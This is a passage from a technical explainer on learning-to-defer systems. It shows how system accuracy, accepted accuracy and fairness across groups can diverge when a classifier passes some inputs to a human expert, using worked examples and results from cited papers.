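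A perfect rejector would have done much better, with a system accuracy of about 98.8%. The simulated expert's errors are random, so the classifier and the expert would both be wrong on only about 0.1174 × 0.1024, or 1.2%, of the tweets. But no real rejector can predict random errors. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a rejector that was given the expert's accuracy for each group of authors, but not which tweets the expert got right, and it reached 93.57%. The first rejector was only about a third of a percentage point below this more realistic standard.

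### Rare classes

All of these figures are averages over inputs, so they can look good even when the system fails on a whole class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show an enlarged heart, and a rejector keeps 700 films. The classifier correctly reads the 680 kept films that are healthy, but calls 14 of the 20 diseased ones healthy. A is 686/700, or 98%, but the classifier misses 70% of the diseased films it keeps. Calling every kept film healthy would give an A of 97.1%.

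Mozannar and Sontag found a pattern of this kind on CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. They simulated a radiologist who did better on films showing a support device, such as a chest tube, and compared three rejectors on five findings. As expected, a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence gave the highest accuracy on accepted films. But it did not give the highest area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased film gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). For enlarged hearts, at every coverage below 50%, the area on accepted films was at least 0.2 higher with their own rejector, which they train together with the classifier, than with the threshold.

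This happened because of the base rate. Most films lack any given finding, so the classifier was very confident when it predicted "no", and the threshold never deferred those predictions. Diseased films that the classifier called healthy therefore stayed with the classifier. The threshold also had the lowest area of the three for the whole system, although all these results rely on a simulated expert.

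In the benchmark of 18 methods, Pugnana and colleagues measured how quickly rare classes disappear from the accepted inputs. For seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most 25% of inputs, they divided that class's share of the accepted inputs by its share of all inputs. A ratio of 1 means that rejection leaves the class mix unchanged. At 70% coverage, the ratio was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods, and the lowest was about 0.375.

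This shift alone raises A. If the rare class makes up 20% of all inputs, a ratio of 0.375 reduces its share of accepted inputs to 7.5%. The accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the common class would then rise from 80% to 92.5%.

To allow for this, Pugnana and colleagues divide a method's error rate on accepted inputs by the error rate of a baseline that always predicts the most common class on those same inputs. Across all their two-class datasets, the best method's relative error fell from about 0.485 at 99% coverage to about 0.365 at 70%. One of the weakest methods trains a separate model to predict the classifier's loss. Its relative error fell only from about 0.544 to 0.529, so rejecting nearly a third of the inputs barely improved it relative to that baseline.

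Two methods, both designed for a good area under the ROC curve, kept the ratio close to 1 at 70% coverage. They reject inputs whose score for the rare class falls between two bounds, so they can keep confident predictions of either class. But at least one of them had a significantly higher error rate than the best methods at some coverages.

### Giving rare classes equal weight

*Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) changes the rejector's objective to the balanced error, which is the equally weighted average of the error rates on the accepted inputs of each class or group of classes. For the 700 accepted films above, the balanced error is the average of 0% and 70%, or 35%, whereas the plain error is 2%.

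The balanced error is hard to minimize because the weight of each mistake depends on the rejector, and the best rejector depends on those weights. If the rejector accepts 20 diseased films, each mistake on one adds a twentieth to that class's error rate. If it accepts only ten, each mistake adds a tenth. Narasimhan and colleagues show that Chow's rule isn't optimal for this error, even if the classifier is trained with fixed extra weight on rare classes.

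Their optimal rule starts from the probability p(y) of each class y. It predicts the class with the largest p(y)/α(y), where α(y) is proportional to the share of all inputs that are accepted and belong to y's group. It rejects the input when:

max p(y)/α(y) < Σ [1/α(y) − μ(y)] p(y) − k

μ(y) is an adjustment for each group, k is the penalty for rejecting, and the sum runs over all classes. Chow's rule compares the largest probability with one fixed threshold, but the right-hand side of this rule changes from input to input. To choose μ and α, Narasimhan and colleagues try a range of adjustments. For each one, they apply the rule, count the inputs it accepts from each group, update α and repeat. They keep the version with the lowest balanced error on held-out data. This doesn't require retraining the classifier.

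They tested the rule on image collections in which many classes have 20 training examples or fewer. On a version of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the balanced error over the range of rejection rates was 0.409 with Chow's rule and 0.205 with theirs. A variant that targets whichever group has the higher error, rare or common classes, cut that group's error from 0.685 to 0.213. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, balanced error fell less, from 0.131 to 0.108. Chow's rule still had the lowest plain error, so a designer has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a rejector.

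Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025) looked for faster ways to do this in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*. One of their three methods rejects the same fraction of inputs from each predicted class, so the rejections can't all come from one class. They tested it on microscope images of lymph nodes, one in ten of which showed a tumour. Every method except Chow's rule did well down to about 80% coverage. Below that, the rule of Narasimhan and colleagues got worse, and at 30% coverage it failed completely. The equal-fraction method kept improving, and its balanced error was close to zero at 5% coverage.

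One possible reason is that the other methods have to estimate how much of the rare class they accept, and the validation set had only about 290 tumour images. Castro and colleagues warn that their own iterative method can overfit for this reason. No method was best across all the simulated data, and the equal-fraction rule fell behind when the rare class was more tightly clustered than the common one. The new methods were clearly faster. One set of simulations took 69 minutes with the older rule and about three with the iterative method, while tuning the equal-fraction rule took negligible time.

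### Groups of people and inputs

A classifier may also do badly on a group that cuts across the classes. Doctors often treat a pleural effusion with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then miss effusions in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this case and four others with misleading cues, in photographs of faces and birds, online comments and pairs of sentences. They set a threshold on the classifier's confidence and measured A separately for each group as coverage fell.

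Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage gained much less. On the sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the bird photographs, the comments and the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the face photographs, where the task was to name the hair colour, it fell as coverage fell. Within that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

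Jones and colleagues explain this with a margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold t removes every input with a margin between −t and t. What remains is the right answers above t and the wrong ones below −t:

A(t) = P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

Suppose the margins of a large group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right on 84% of this group at full coverage, and on 96% of the inputs it keeps with a threshold of 1. If a small group's margins have the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.25, the same threshold lowers its accuracy from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

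A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each rejector with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of a group of 900 and 60% of a group of 100, and the rejector keeps 70% of all right answers and 30% of all wrong ones. The reference would keep those same percentages in each group. Accuracy would rise to 95.5% in the large group and 77.8% in the small one, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 18. The rejectors they tested did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

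Near full coverage, the rejector removes only borderline inputs, whose margins are close to zero. Jones and colleagues show that the worst group can match the reference only if it has more than its share of these inputs. If the classifier errs on 30% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, the fraction of inputs that are borderline must be at least six times as high in the worst group as in everyone else. A large accuracy gap therefore makes the condition hard to meet. When the two groups' margin distributions differ only by a shift, as they roughly do for the X-rays, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold, for a broad class of distributions.

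This suggests closing the gap before adding a rejector. Jones and colleagues retrained their classifiers to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst. Rejection then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the rate of the group-blind reference, though small shortfalls remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. This training needs a group label for every example, which hospitals and companies may not have. Narasimhan and colleagues applied Chow's rule to a classifier trained this way and got a balanced error of 0.197 on ImageNet, slightly better than the 0.205 they got from their own rule without retraining.

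None of the tests by Jones and colleagues included an expert. An expert could correct the classifier's mistakes on a group it serves badly, but only on the inputs passed to her, and the classifier keeps those on which it is confidently wrong. Mozannar and Sontag examined the whole system in their hate-speech experiment. They used a language model to guess which tweets were in African-American English and measured the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that the system flagged as hateful or offensive. The difference in this rate between those tweets and the rest was 0.226 with the classifier alone and about 0.03 with the fair simulated expert alone. The system that chose between them by confidence raised accuracy from 88.26% to 93.22%, but its difference was 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

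Mozannar and Sontag don't trace the cause, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless tweets in one dialect and 20% in the other, and the expert wrongly flags 5% in both. If the classifier's confidence is high on its mistakes in the first dialect and low on those in the second, the rejector sends only the mistakes in the second dialect to the expert. The expert repeats 5% of them, so the rate stays at 40% in the first dialect and falls to 1% in the second. The gap grows from 20 points to 39, even though neither rate rises.

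The rejector that Mozannar and Sontag trained together with the classifier widened the gap less, to 0.294, but it wasn't consistently fairer. When they simulated an expert who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English, their system had a gap of 0.231, while the confidence-based system's was about 0.15, smaller than the classifier's own. Both systems were fairer with this less fair expert, perhaps because the expert's errors partly offset the classifier's. Testing the classifier and the expert separately would not have predicted either result, so error rates for each group have to be measured on the system's final answers.

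## Why can system accuracy rise while accepted accuracy falls?

Suppose a hospital changes its rejector and tests the old and new versions on the same films. With the new version, the final reports are right more often, but the classifier is right less often on the films it keeps. This can happen when films move from the classifier to the radiologist. Moving a film tends to raise system accuracy, S, if the radiologist is more likely than the classifier to read it correctly. The same move tends to lower accepted accuracy, A, if the film was easier for the classifier than the other films it keeps.

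### Moving a few inputs

Take a rejector that accepts a share c of all inputs, on which the classifier has accuracy A. Its designer changes it so that it defers a further share m of all inputs. On these, the classifier is right at rate p and the expert at rate q. Every other input keeps the answer it had. The system loses mp right answers from the classifier and gains mq from the expert, both as shares of all inputs, so:

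change in S = m(q − p)

Before the change, the classifier's right answers on accepted inputs made up cA of all inputs. Afterwards they make up cA − mp, and the accepted share is c − m. The new accepted accuracy is (cA − mp)/(c − m). Subtracting A leaves:

change in A = m(A − p)/(c − m)

S rises if the expert is more accurate than the classifier on the moved inputs (q > p). A rises if the classifier is less accurate on the moved inputs than on its accepted inputs as a whole (p < A), so the expert's accuracy doesn't affect A. Below, inputs are "hard" if p is below A and "easy" if p is above A. An input that the classifier gets right 85% of the time is easy if A is 80% and hard if A is 95%.

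If the rejector instead accepts inputs that it used to defer, and these make up a share m of all inputs, system accuracy S changes by m(p − q) and accepted accuracy A changes by m(p − A)/(c + m).

The same step gives the changes in the other two accuracies. Choice accuracy, R, changes by m(q − p)/d, where d is the share of inputs that exactly one of the two gets right. Error-detection accuracy, Q, changes by m(1 − 2p), which also follows from Condessa and colleagues' formula for Q in terms of A and the rejected fraction.

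When p and q are equal, moving inputs leaves S unchanged. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the machine each have one of two pieces of information, and each is right half the time on every input. S is 50% however the rejector divides the inputs between them. Only a predictor that combines both pieces can do better.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) estimates q − p for inputs at a rejector's cut-off. One of its datasets is synthetic, with some inputs that suit the expert and others that suit the model. At 20% coverage, the expert was 35.6 percentage points less accurate than the model on the inputs at the cut-off, so the rejector was deferring too much. At 60% coverage, the expert was 48.5 points more accurate, so the rejector was deferring too little. S was highest between 40% and 50% coverage,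 where the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to show a difference.

The expert can be more accurate than the classifier on the deferred inputs as a whole but less accurate on those at the cut-off. On the same synthetic data, the expert's average advantage across all deferred inputs stayed positive, rising from about 9.5 points when the rejector deferred everything to 41.7 points at 90% coverage. At 20% coverage, deferring was therefore better than not deferring at all, but the rejector could have raised S by leaving some of the deferred inputs to the classifier.

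A designer who could rank inputs by q − p would defer those with the largest difference first. Each deferred input would then add no more to S than the one before, and S would peak where the difference reached zero. Yu and colleagues prove a more general version of this for savings in cost. A need not peak at the same place, because it doesn't depend on q.

### Taking back hard inputs

Policy X from the three-group example accepts group 1 and defers groups 2 and 3. A designer might arrive at it by deferring every group on which the classifier is right less than 84% of the time, because the expert is right on 84% of all inputs. This rule defers group 2 even though the classifier is right on 70% of that group and the expert on only 60%.

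Policy Y defers only group 3, so the classifier now handles group 2 as well. Group 2 is 0.2 of the inputs, so system accuracy S rises by 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.60), or 2 points, from 87% to 89%. Accepted accuracy A falls by 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.70)/0.8, or 6.25 points, from 95% to 88.75%. R rises from 64.9% to 72.4%, and Q rises from 72% to 80% because the classifier is right on most of group 2.

Under policy Y, the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to 70% for the 200 inputs in group 2, and the answers to the other 800 stay the same. A falls only because it is now an average over a larger and harder set. The expert's accuracy on deferred inputs rises from 75% to 90% because she no longer answers the group she is worst at. Neither the classifier nor the expert has changed, but someone who looked only at these two accuracies would conclude that the classifier had got worse and the expert had improved.

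A tiring expert produces the same pattern. Suppose a radiologist is equally accurate on all films at any given moment, but her accuracy falls from 95% in the morning to 85% by late afternoon. To maximize S, the rejector should keep a film whenever the classifier is more likely to be right than she is. In the morning, it keeps only films on which the classifier has more than a 95% chance of being right. By late afternoon, it also keeps films on which that chance is between 85% and 95%. These extra films lower A, because the classifier is less likely to be right on them than on any film kept in the morning. S also falls as the radiologist tires, but it stays higher than it would with the morning's cut-off, because the classifier is now more likely than she is to be right on the extra films.

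Mou and colleagues built rejectors that adjust in this way. They use the term "temporal crossing" for the moment when the expert's chance of being right passes the classifier's. If the expert stays better than the classifier on an input all day, or stays worse, the best decision for that input never changes, so tracking the time gains nothing. One of their simulated experts follows the accuracy of a real annotator who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly and then became much less accurate. With this expert, an ordinary rejector that had no information about time reached an S of 90.4%, and the one that tracks the expert's recent record reached 93.7%.

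### Deferring easy inputs to a better expert

S can also rise while A falls when the rejector defers more. Suppose 1,000 new inputs are split evenly into an easy half and a hard half. On the easy half, the classifier is right 96% of the time and the expert 99%. On the hard half, the classifier is right 80% of the time and the expert 75%. As before, their errors are independent within each half.

| | c | S | A | Q | R |
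|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 52.5% |
| Defer the easy half | 50% | 89.5% | 80% | 42% | 60% |
| Defer the hard half | 50% | 85.5% | 96% | 58% | 40% |

Deferring the easy half adds 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.96), or 1.5 points, to system accuracy (S). It also removes the inputs the classifier handles best, so accepted accuracy (A) drops from 88% to 80%. Rejector accuracy (Q) falls to 42% because the rejector defers 480 inputs that the classifier would have gotten right.

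A threshold on the classifier's confidence would more naturally defer the hard half. A would then rise to 96%, but S would fall to 85.5%, below the score for never deferring. Both policies accept half of the inputs, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. For systems without an expert, Condessa and colleagues hold that when two rejectors reject the same number of a classifier's answers, the better one keeps more correct answers. Deferring the hard half is clearly better by that standard. But when an expert answers the deferred inputs, a policy that is better by that standard can make the whole system less accurate.

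This policy gives an S of 89.5%, compared with 87.5% for random deferral at 50% coverage. If the rejector has only the information about which half an input belongs to, no other policy does better. Its A is 80%, however, which is lower than the 88% the classifier would get on all inputs, so A makes the rejector look worse than one that defers at random.

This pattern depends on the expert being more accurate on some inputs than on others. If she were equally accurate on every input, and more accurate than the classifier on the easy ones, her advantage would be even larger on the hard ones. A rejector trained to maximize S would then defer the hard inputs first, and A would rise. So when a well-trained rejector defers easy inputs and keeps hard ones, the likely reason is that the expert is weak on the hard ones. In simulations by Madras and colleagues, the models that learned to defer sent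 the decision-maker more cases from the subgroup on which he or she was reliable. This lowers A if the classifier also does well on that subgroup.

Improving S can require many expert readings. In the two-group example, the expert has to read 500 inputs to prevent 15 errors, or about 33 readings per error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* shows that the best rule for a fixed classifier defers an input only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of calling the expert. The expert is 3 points more accurate than the classifier on the easy half, so if a reading costs more than 3% of the cost of an error, the system should keep those inputs too.

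### Changing the classifier or the expert

So far only the rejector has changed. Suppose instead that the rejector sends the same inputs to the same places as before, while the classifier and the expert each become better or worse. Coverage stays at c, and the formula for system accuracy gives:

change in S = c × (change in A) + (1 − c) × (change in E)

E is the expert's accuracy on the deferred inputs. Suppose that under policy X, the hospital switches to a cheaper classifier and A falls from 95% to 93%, while training raises E from 75% to 80%. S rises by 0.8 points, because 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 5 = 0.8.

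For system accuracy S to rise while accepted accuracy A falls, the expert's improvement must exceed c/(1 − c) times the classifier's decline, where c is coverage. That multiple is 1.5 at 60% coverage and nine at 90%, so at 90% coverage the expert would have to improve by more than 18 points to offset a 2-point fall in A. In systems that automate most of their work, a changed rejector is therefore usually a more plausible explanation than a better expert.

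Here the fall in A means that some people do get worse answers. The cheaper classifier makes 12 more errors on the 600 inputs that policy X accepts. The expert's improvement on other inputs outweighs these errors in the total, but it doesn't help the people who receive those 12 wrong answers.

If the expert's accuracy is fixed as well, the last term disappears and the change in S is c times the change in A, so the two move in the same direction. If retraining the classifier raises S and lowers A, either the set of accepted inputs or the expert's answers to the rest must have changed.

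Retraining often changes which inputs the rejector accepts, because the rejector relies on the classifier's output or learns from its errors. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) measured the effect of training data by changing the proportion of majority-class examples, then retraining both the classifier and the rejector, aiming each time to defer 10% of cases. On a hate-speech dataset, the minority class's share of deferred cases rose from 47.2% to 92.5% with one type of rejector, and two other types gave similar results. After an update like that, the old and new values of A are measured on quite different sets of inputs.

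A tester can separate the effects by making the change in two steps on the same test inputs. The tester first runs the new classifier with the old keep-or-defer decisions, which shows whether its answers have improved on the inputs the old system accepted. Switching to the new decisions then shows the effect of changing which inputs are accepted. The size of each effect can depend on which change comes first, but the total does not.

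The formulas for moving inputs also assume that deferring one input doesn't affect the answers to the others, an assumption that Palomba and colleagues state. It may not hold if the expert is overworked. Suppose the system already defers 40% of inputs, then defers another 10% on which the expert is 5 points more accurate than the classifier. S should rise by half a point. But if the extra work makes the expert 1.25 points less accurate on the original 40%, that cancels the gain. A would still change as the formula predicts, because the expert's workload doesn't affect the classifier.

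### Diagnosing a change

With the same classifier, expert and test inputs, the changes in coverage, S and A together show what kind of inputs moved.

| Coverage | S | A | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Rises | The rejector deferred hard inputs, and the expert is better on them |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | It deferred easy inputs, and the expert is better still on them |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | It deferred hard inputs, and the expert is even worse on them |
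| Falls | Falls | Falls | It deferred easy inputs, and the expert is worse on them |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | It took back easy inputs on which the expert was worse |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | It took back hard inputs on which the expert was even worse |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | It took back easy inputs on which the expert was better |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | It took back hard inputs on which the expert was better |

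If system accuracy S and accepted accuracy A move in opposite directions while the rejector's decisions stay the same, the table doesn't apply. The expert's accuracy must have changed by enough to outweigh the change in the classifier's.

The easiest failure to miss is one where coverage and system accuracy fall while accepted accuracy rises. A team that tests its classifier and rejector without the expert will see accepted accuracy improve and may release the new version, even though the final answers are worse. In the two-group example, deferring the hard half causes this failure.

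The table assumes that inputs move in one direction only. A new rejector will often defer some inputs that the old one kept and keep some that the old one deferred. If the two shares are equal, coverage doesn't change. Write p₁ and q₁ for the two accuracies on the newly deferred inputs, and p₂ and q₂ for those on the inputs taken back. Then:

change in S = m[(q₁ − p₁) − (q₂ − p₂)]

change in A = m(p₂ − p₁)/c

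In the two-group example, switching from deferring the hard half to deferring the easy half raises system accuracy by 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.05), or 4 points, and lowers accepted accuracy by 16 points. When the share of inputs that moved from kept to deferred differs from the share that moved the other way, it is safest to examine the two sets separately, since the net change in coverage can hide most of the movement.

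A column headed "classifier accuracy" in a published table may not show A. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), it shows the classifier's accuracy on all inputs, including those the rejector defers. One method there has a classifier accuracy of 35.1% but a coverage of zero, so it has no accepted accuracy. Its system accuracy comes entirely from the models that answer in the classifier's place. Changing which inputs a fixed classifier defers cannot change its accuracy on all inputs, so a change in that column means the classifier itself is different.

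### When the fall in accepted accuracy matters

If all errors are equally harmful, whether the model or a reviewer makes them, the fall in accepted accuracy doesn't matter. The total harm then depends only on the share of final answers that are wrong, 1 − S. Yu and colleagues make this assumption in their study of warm-water days on the Columbia River, where a reviewer's error has the same consequences as the model's. Under this assumption, policy Y is better than policy X despite its lower A.

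Errors can still differ in severity. Yu and colleagues set the penalty for missing a harmful warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1, figures they chose for illustration. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest expected penalty defers a prediction of "cool" when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but defers a prediction of "warm" only when that chance exceeds one in three. The system therefore accepts many doubtful "warm" predictions because false alarms carry a small penalty, and this lowers A.

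The fall in accepted accuracy matters more if an error that nobody reviewed is worse than an expert's error. A hospital might take this view because of its legal liability, or because a radiologist who is unsure can ask for another scan. Several formulations of learning to defer allow for such differences. Mozannar and Sontag define the system's loss with one cost function for the classifier and another for the expert. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests a cost for each expert that combines a weight that applies when the expert is wrong with a fee for each use.

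Let an unreviewed error cost w times as much as an expert's error, and leave out the fee. Deferring an input then lowers the expected cost if:

w(1 − p) > 1 − q

For group 2, 1 − p is 0.30 and 1 − q is 0.40, so deferring is better once w exceeds 4/3. The totals are consistent with this threshold. Policy X leaves 30 errors by the classifier and 100 by the expert, and policy Y leaves 90 by the classifier and 20 by the expert. Policy Y makes 20 fewer errors overall but 60 more unreviewed ones. If an unreviewed error counts 50% more than an expert's, the weighted error total is 145 for policy X and 155 for policy Y.

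Deferring the easy half of the two-group example has the opposite result. It cuts the classifier's errors on accepted inputs from 120 to 100 and adds 5 errors by the expert. This is an improvement if all errors count equally, and a larger one if unreviewed errors count more. A falls by 8 points, more than under policy Y, even though there are fewer unreviewed errors. Deferring more inputs never adds unreviewed errors, but returning deferred inputs to the classifier does unless it is right on all of them.

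It therefore helps to report the number of unreviewed errors alongside A. As a share of all inputs, this number is c(1 − A). Ali and colleagues, who classified orthopaedic notes, count these errors and compare them with the number the classifier would make if it answered everything. In the three-group example, the classifier would make 180 errors without deferring. Policy X leaves 30 errors unreviewed, a reduction of 83%, and policy Y leaves 90, a reduction of 50%.

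The fall also matters if someone has promised a minimum accuracy for automatic answers. A hospital would have reason to make such a promise if it let software report normal X-rays without a human reader, since patients would want to know how far to trust those reports. Policy Y would not meet a promised minimum of 90%, because its A is 88.75%. If the hospital chose inputs from group 2 at random, it could still take back 150 of the 200 before A dropped below 90%. S would then be 88.5%, half a point lower than under policy Y. With a promised minimum of 95%, the hospital could not take back any of them, and S would be 2 points lower than under policy Y.

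A promise about A can also discourage useful deferrals. In the two-group example, a minimum of 85% would rule out deferring the easy half, because A would drop to 80%. The hospital could meet the minimum by keeping all the inputs, but this would lead to 15 more errors in total and 20 more unreviewed errors. A limit on unreviewed errors as a share of all inputs would avoid this problem. But it would do less for the people whose inputs the classifier still answers, since one in five of them would get a wrong answer however few they were.

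## Which accuracy does each way of training a rejector improve?

Each of the three accuracies has its own best rule for deferring. A training method improves the accuracy a designer cares about most only if the rejector it produces comes close to the best rule for that accuracy.

### The best rule for each accuracy

Let p be the classifier's chance of being right on an input and q the expert's, and suppose for now that the designer knows both. The best rule for error-detection accuracy, Q, defers when p is below one half, because the classifier is then more likely to be wrong than right. The best rule for accepted accuracy, A, at a given coverage defers the inputs with the lowest p. The best rule for both system accuracy, S, and choice accuracy, R, defers when q exceeds p.

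In the three-group example, p is 95%, 70% and 55%, and q is 90%, 60% and 90%. If the rejector has only the group to go on, the rules choose three different policies:

| To maximize | Defer when | Policy | Q | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | p is below 50% | Accept everything | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| A at 60% coverage | p is among the lowest 40% | X | 72% | 95% | 87% |
| S | q is above p | Y | 80% | 88.75% | 89% |

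Q and A disagree here only because the rule for Q also sets the coverage. With a fixed classifier and a fixed coverage c, the earlier formulas for Q and A0 combine into:

Q = 2cA + (1 − c) − A0

Anything that raises A then also raises Q. S has no such link to A, because S also depends on q, which appears in neither A nor Q. A method that never uses the expert's answers can therefore be designed to improve A and Q, but it can improve S only by chance or because the expert is about equally accurate on all inputs.

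### A threshold on confidence

The simplest method is to train the classifier alone and then set a cut-off on its confidence. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right answer.

If the cut-off is set by a target coverage, A depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a classifier reports 0.99 when its chance of being right is 90%, and 0.95 when its chance is 80%. Both scores are too high, but their order is right, so the cut-off still gives the highest A possible at that coverage. The values matter when the designer compares them with something else, such as a radiologist's accuracy. If the radiologist is right on 85% of all films, the system should defer the films on which the classifier's chance of being right is 80%, but a rule that compares the reported 0.95 with 0.85 would keep them.

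### A second model that predicts errors

A designer who doubts the classifier's confidence can train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. The classifier answers held-out inputs, someone marks each answer right or wrong, and the second model learns to predict the mark from the input and the answer. The inputs should be held out because a large network may get almost all of its training examples right, which leaves few mistakes to learn from.

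In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024) used this method for a model that rewrites a sentence so that it makes sense outside its original passage. A sentence can have many acceptable rewrites, so comparing the output with a single reference answer would mark good rewrites as wrong. People therefore labelled 2,000 examples by hand. Such labels apply only to one model's outputs, so they must be collected again for each new model.

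Their rejector gives each output a score r and accepts it if r is above zero. Accepting a wrong output costs 1 and rejecting any output costs k, so the best rule is Chow's, which accepts when the chance of being right is above 1 − k. These costs change in jumps, which makes them hard to minimize directly. Mohri and colleagues replace them with a smooth loss, where a is 1 for a right output and −1 for a wrong one:

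loss = exp[u(r − a)/2] + k exp(−vr)

They prove that minimizing this loss also minimizes the original cost if the constants u and v satisfy 2vk/u = k exp(u/2) + (1 − k) exp(−u/2). For k = 0.1 and u = 1, v is about 3.6. The condition makes the best score cross zero exactly where the chance of being right is 1 − k. A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy has no built-in cut-off, so the designer has to pick one afterwards.

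At half the original error rate, their method improved coverage by about 25% over the baselines and came within about 3% of the theoretical limit. This is a gain in coverage at a fixed A, and it has no bearing on S because there was no expert. The weak results of the loss-predicting method in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark suggest that a second model doesn't always beat plain confidence.

### Adding the expert's answers

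Improving S deliberately requires some estimate of q. One way is to train a second model, on past inputs with the expert's recorded answers, to predict the probability that the expert will be right. The system then defers when this probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag credit this method to Raghu and colleagues and use it as their "confidence" baseline, although it compares two estimates and has no fixed threshold. If both estimates are exact, this rule maximizes S.

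A more direct version, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* uses as a baseline, trains one model to predict a target that is 1 if only the classifier is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 otherwise. The target's average on inputs of a given kind is p − q, so the designer can defer the inputs with the lowest predictions first and stop at any coverage.

Neither method changes the classifier, so full-coverage accuracy, A0, stays where it was. Any gain in S comes from a better choice of inputs.

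### Training the classifier and rejector together

Joint training lets the classifier change too. Mozannar and Sontag start from what they call the 0-1 system loss. Writing 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the loss on one input is:

loss = 1[classifier wrong] × 1[kept] + 1[expert wrong] × 1[deferred]

The average of this loss over all inputs is 1 − S, so minimizing it maximizes system accuracy. But training adjusts a network in small steps, and a small step usually leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

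Their surrogate treats "defer" as an extra class. The network gives a probability to each possible answer and to "defer", and these sum to 1. If P(y) is the probability of the right answer, then:

loss = −log P(y) − 1[expert right] × log P(defer)

For a film that shows an effusion, the network might give a probability of 0.5 to "effusion", 0.2 to "no effusion" and 0.3 to "defer". If the radiologist misread the film, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training raises the probability of "effusion". If she read it correctly, the loss also includes −log 0.3, or 1.20, and training raises the probabilities of "effusion" and "defer" and lowers that of "no effusion". Once trained, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest probability.

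Mozannar and Sontag prove that this surrogate is consistent, meaning that if the network could represent any function, minimizing the surrogate would give the best rule for S. At the minimum, the output for each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the output for "defer" is q/(1 + q). If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the radiologist is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the three outputs are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. The system defers because the output for "defer" is the largest, and this is the correct choice because the radiologist is right with probability 0.9, while the classifier's best answer is right with probability 0.8.

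### The weight alpha

The surrogate penalizes the classifier for not giving the right answer on an input the expert gets right, even if the system is going to defer that input. Mozannar and Sontag therefore multiply the term −log P(y) by a weight, α, on the inputs the expert gets right. With α = 1 the surrogate is unchanged. With α = 0 the classifier learns its answers only from the inputs the expert gets wrong, so a simple classifier that cannot fit all the data can fit those inputs instead.

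The drawback, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out, is that any value of α other than 1 breaks the consistency. A short calculation shows how. If the expert's chance of error on an input doesn't depend on which answer is correct, the minimum of the weighted surrogate defers when:

q ≥ p(1 − q + αq)

With α = 1, this is the best rule for S. With α = 0 and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the system defers to any expert who is right at least 49% of the time. A flexible network trained this way could defer far too often and lower system accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag tune α, and in their hate-speech experiment they chose it on validation data.

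### Why full-coverage accuracy can fall

Mozannar and Sontag motivate joint training with a two-group example. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose classes no straight boundary can separate. The classifier and the rejector are each limited to one straight boundary, so a classifier trained on both groups will probably fit neither. The best pair is a classifier that fits the smaller group and a rejector that separates the groups and defers the larger one to the expert.

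Suppose that 600 of 1,000 inputs belong to the larger group and that the rejector defers all of them, however the classifier was trained. With made-up accuracies for the classifier, the effect could look like this:

| Classifier trained | Right in larger group | Right in smaller group | A0 | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 60% | 72% | 60% | 84% |
| With the rejector | 50% | 95% | 68% | 95% | 98% |

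Joint training raises S by 14 points and lowers A0 by 4. The lower A0 does no harm as long as the expert answers the larger group, but if she is away and the classifier has to answer everything, the jointly trained classifier is the worse choice.

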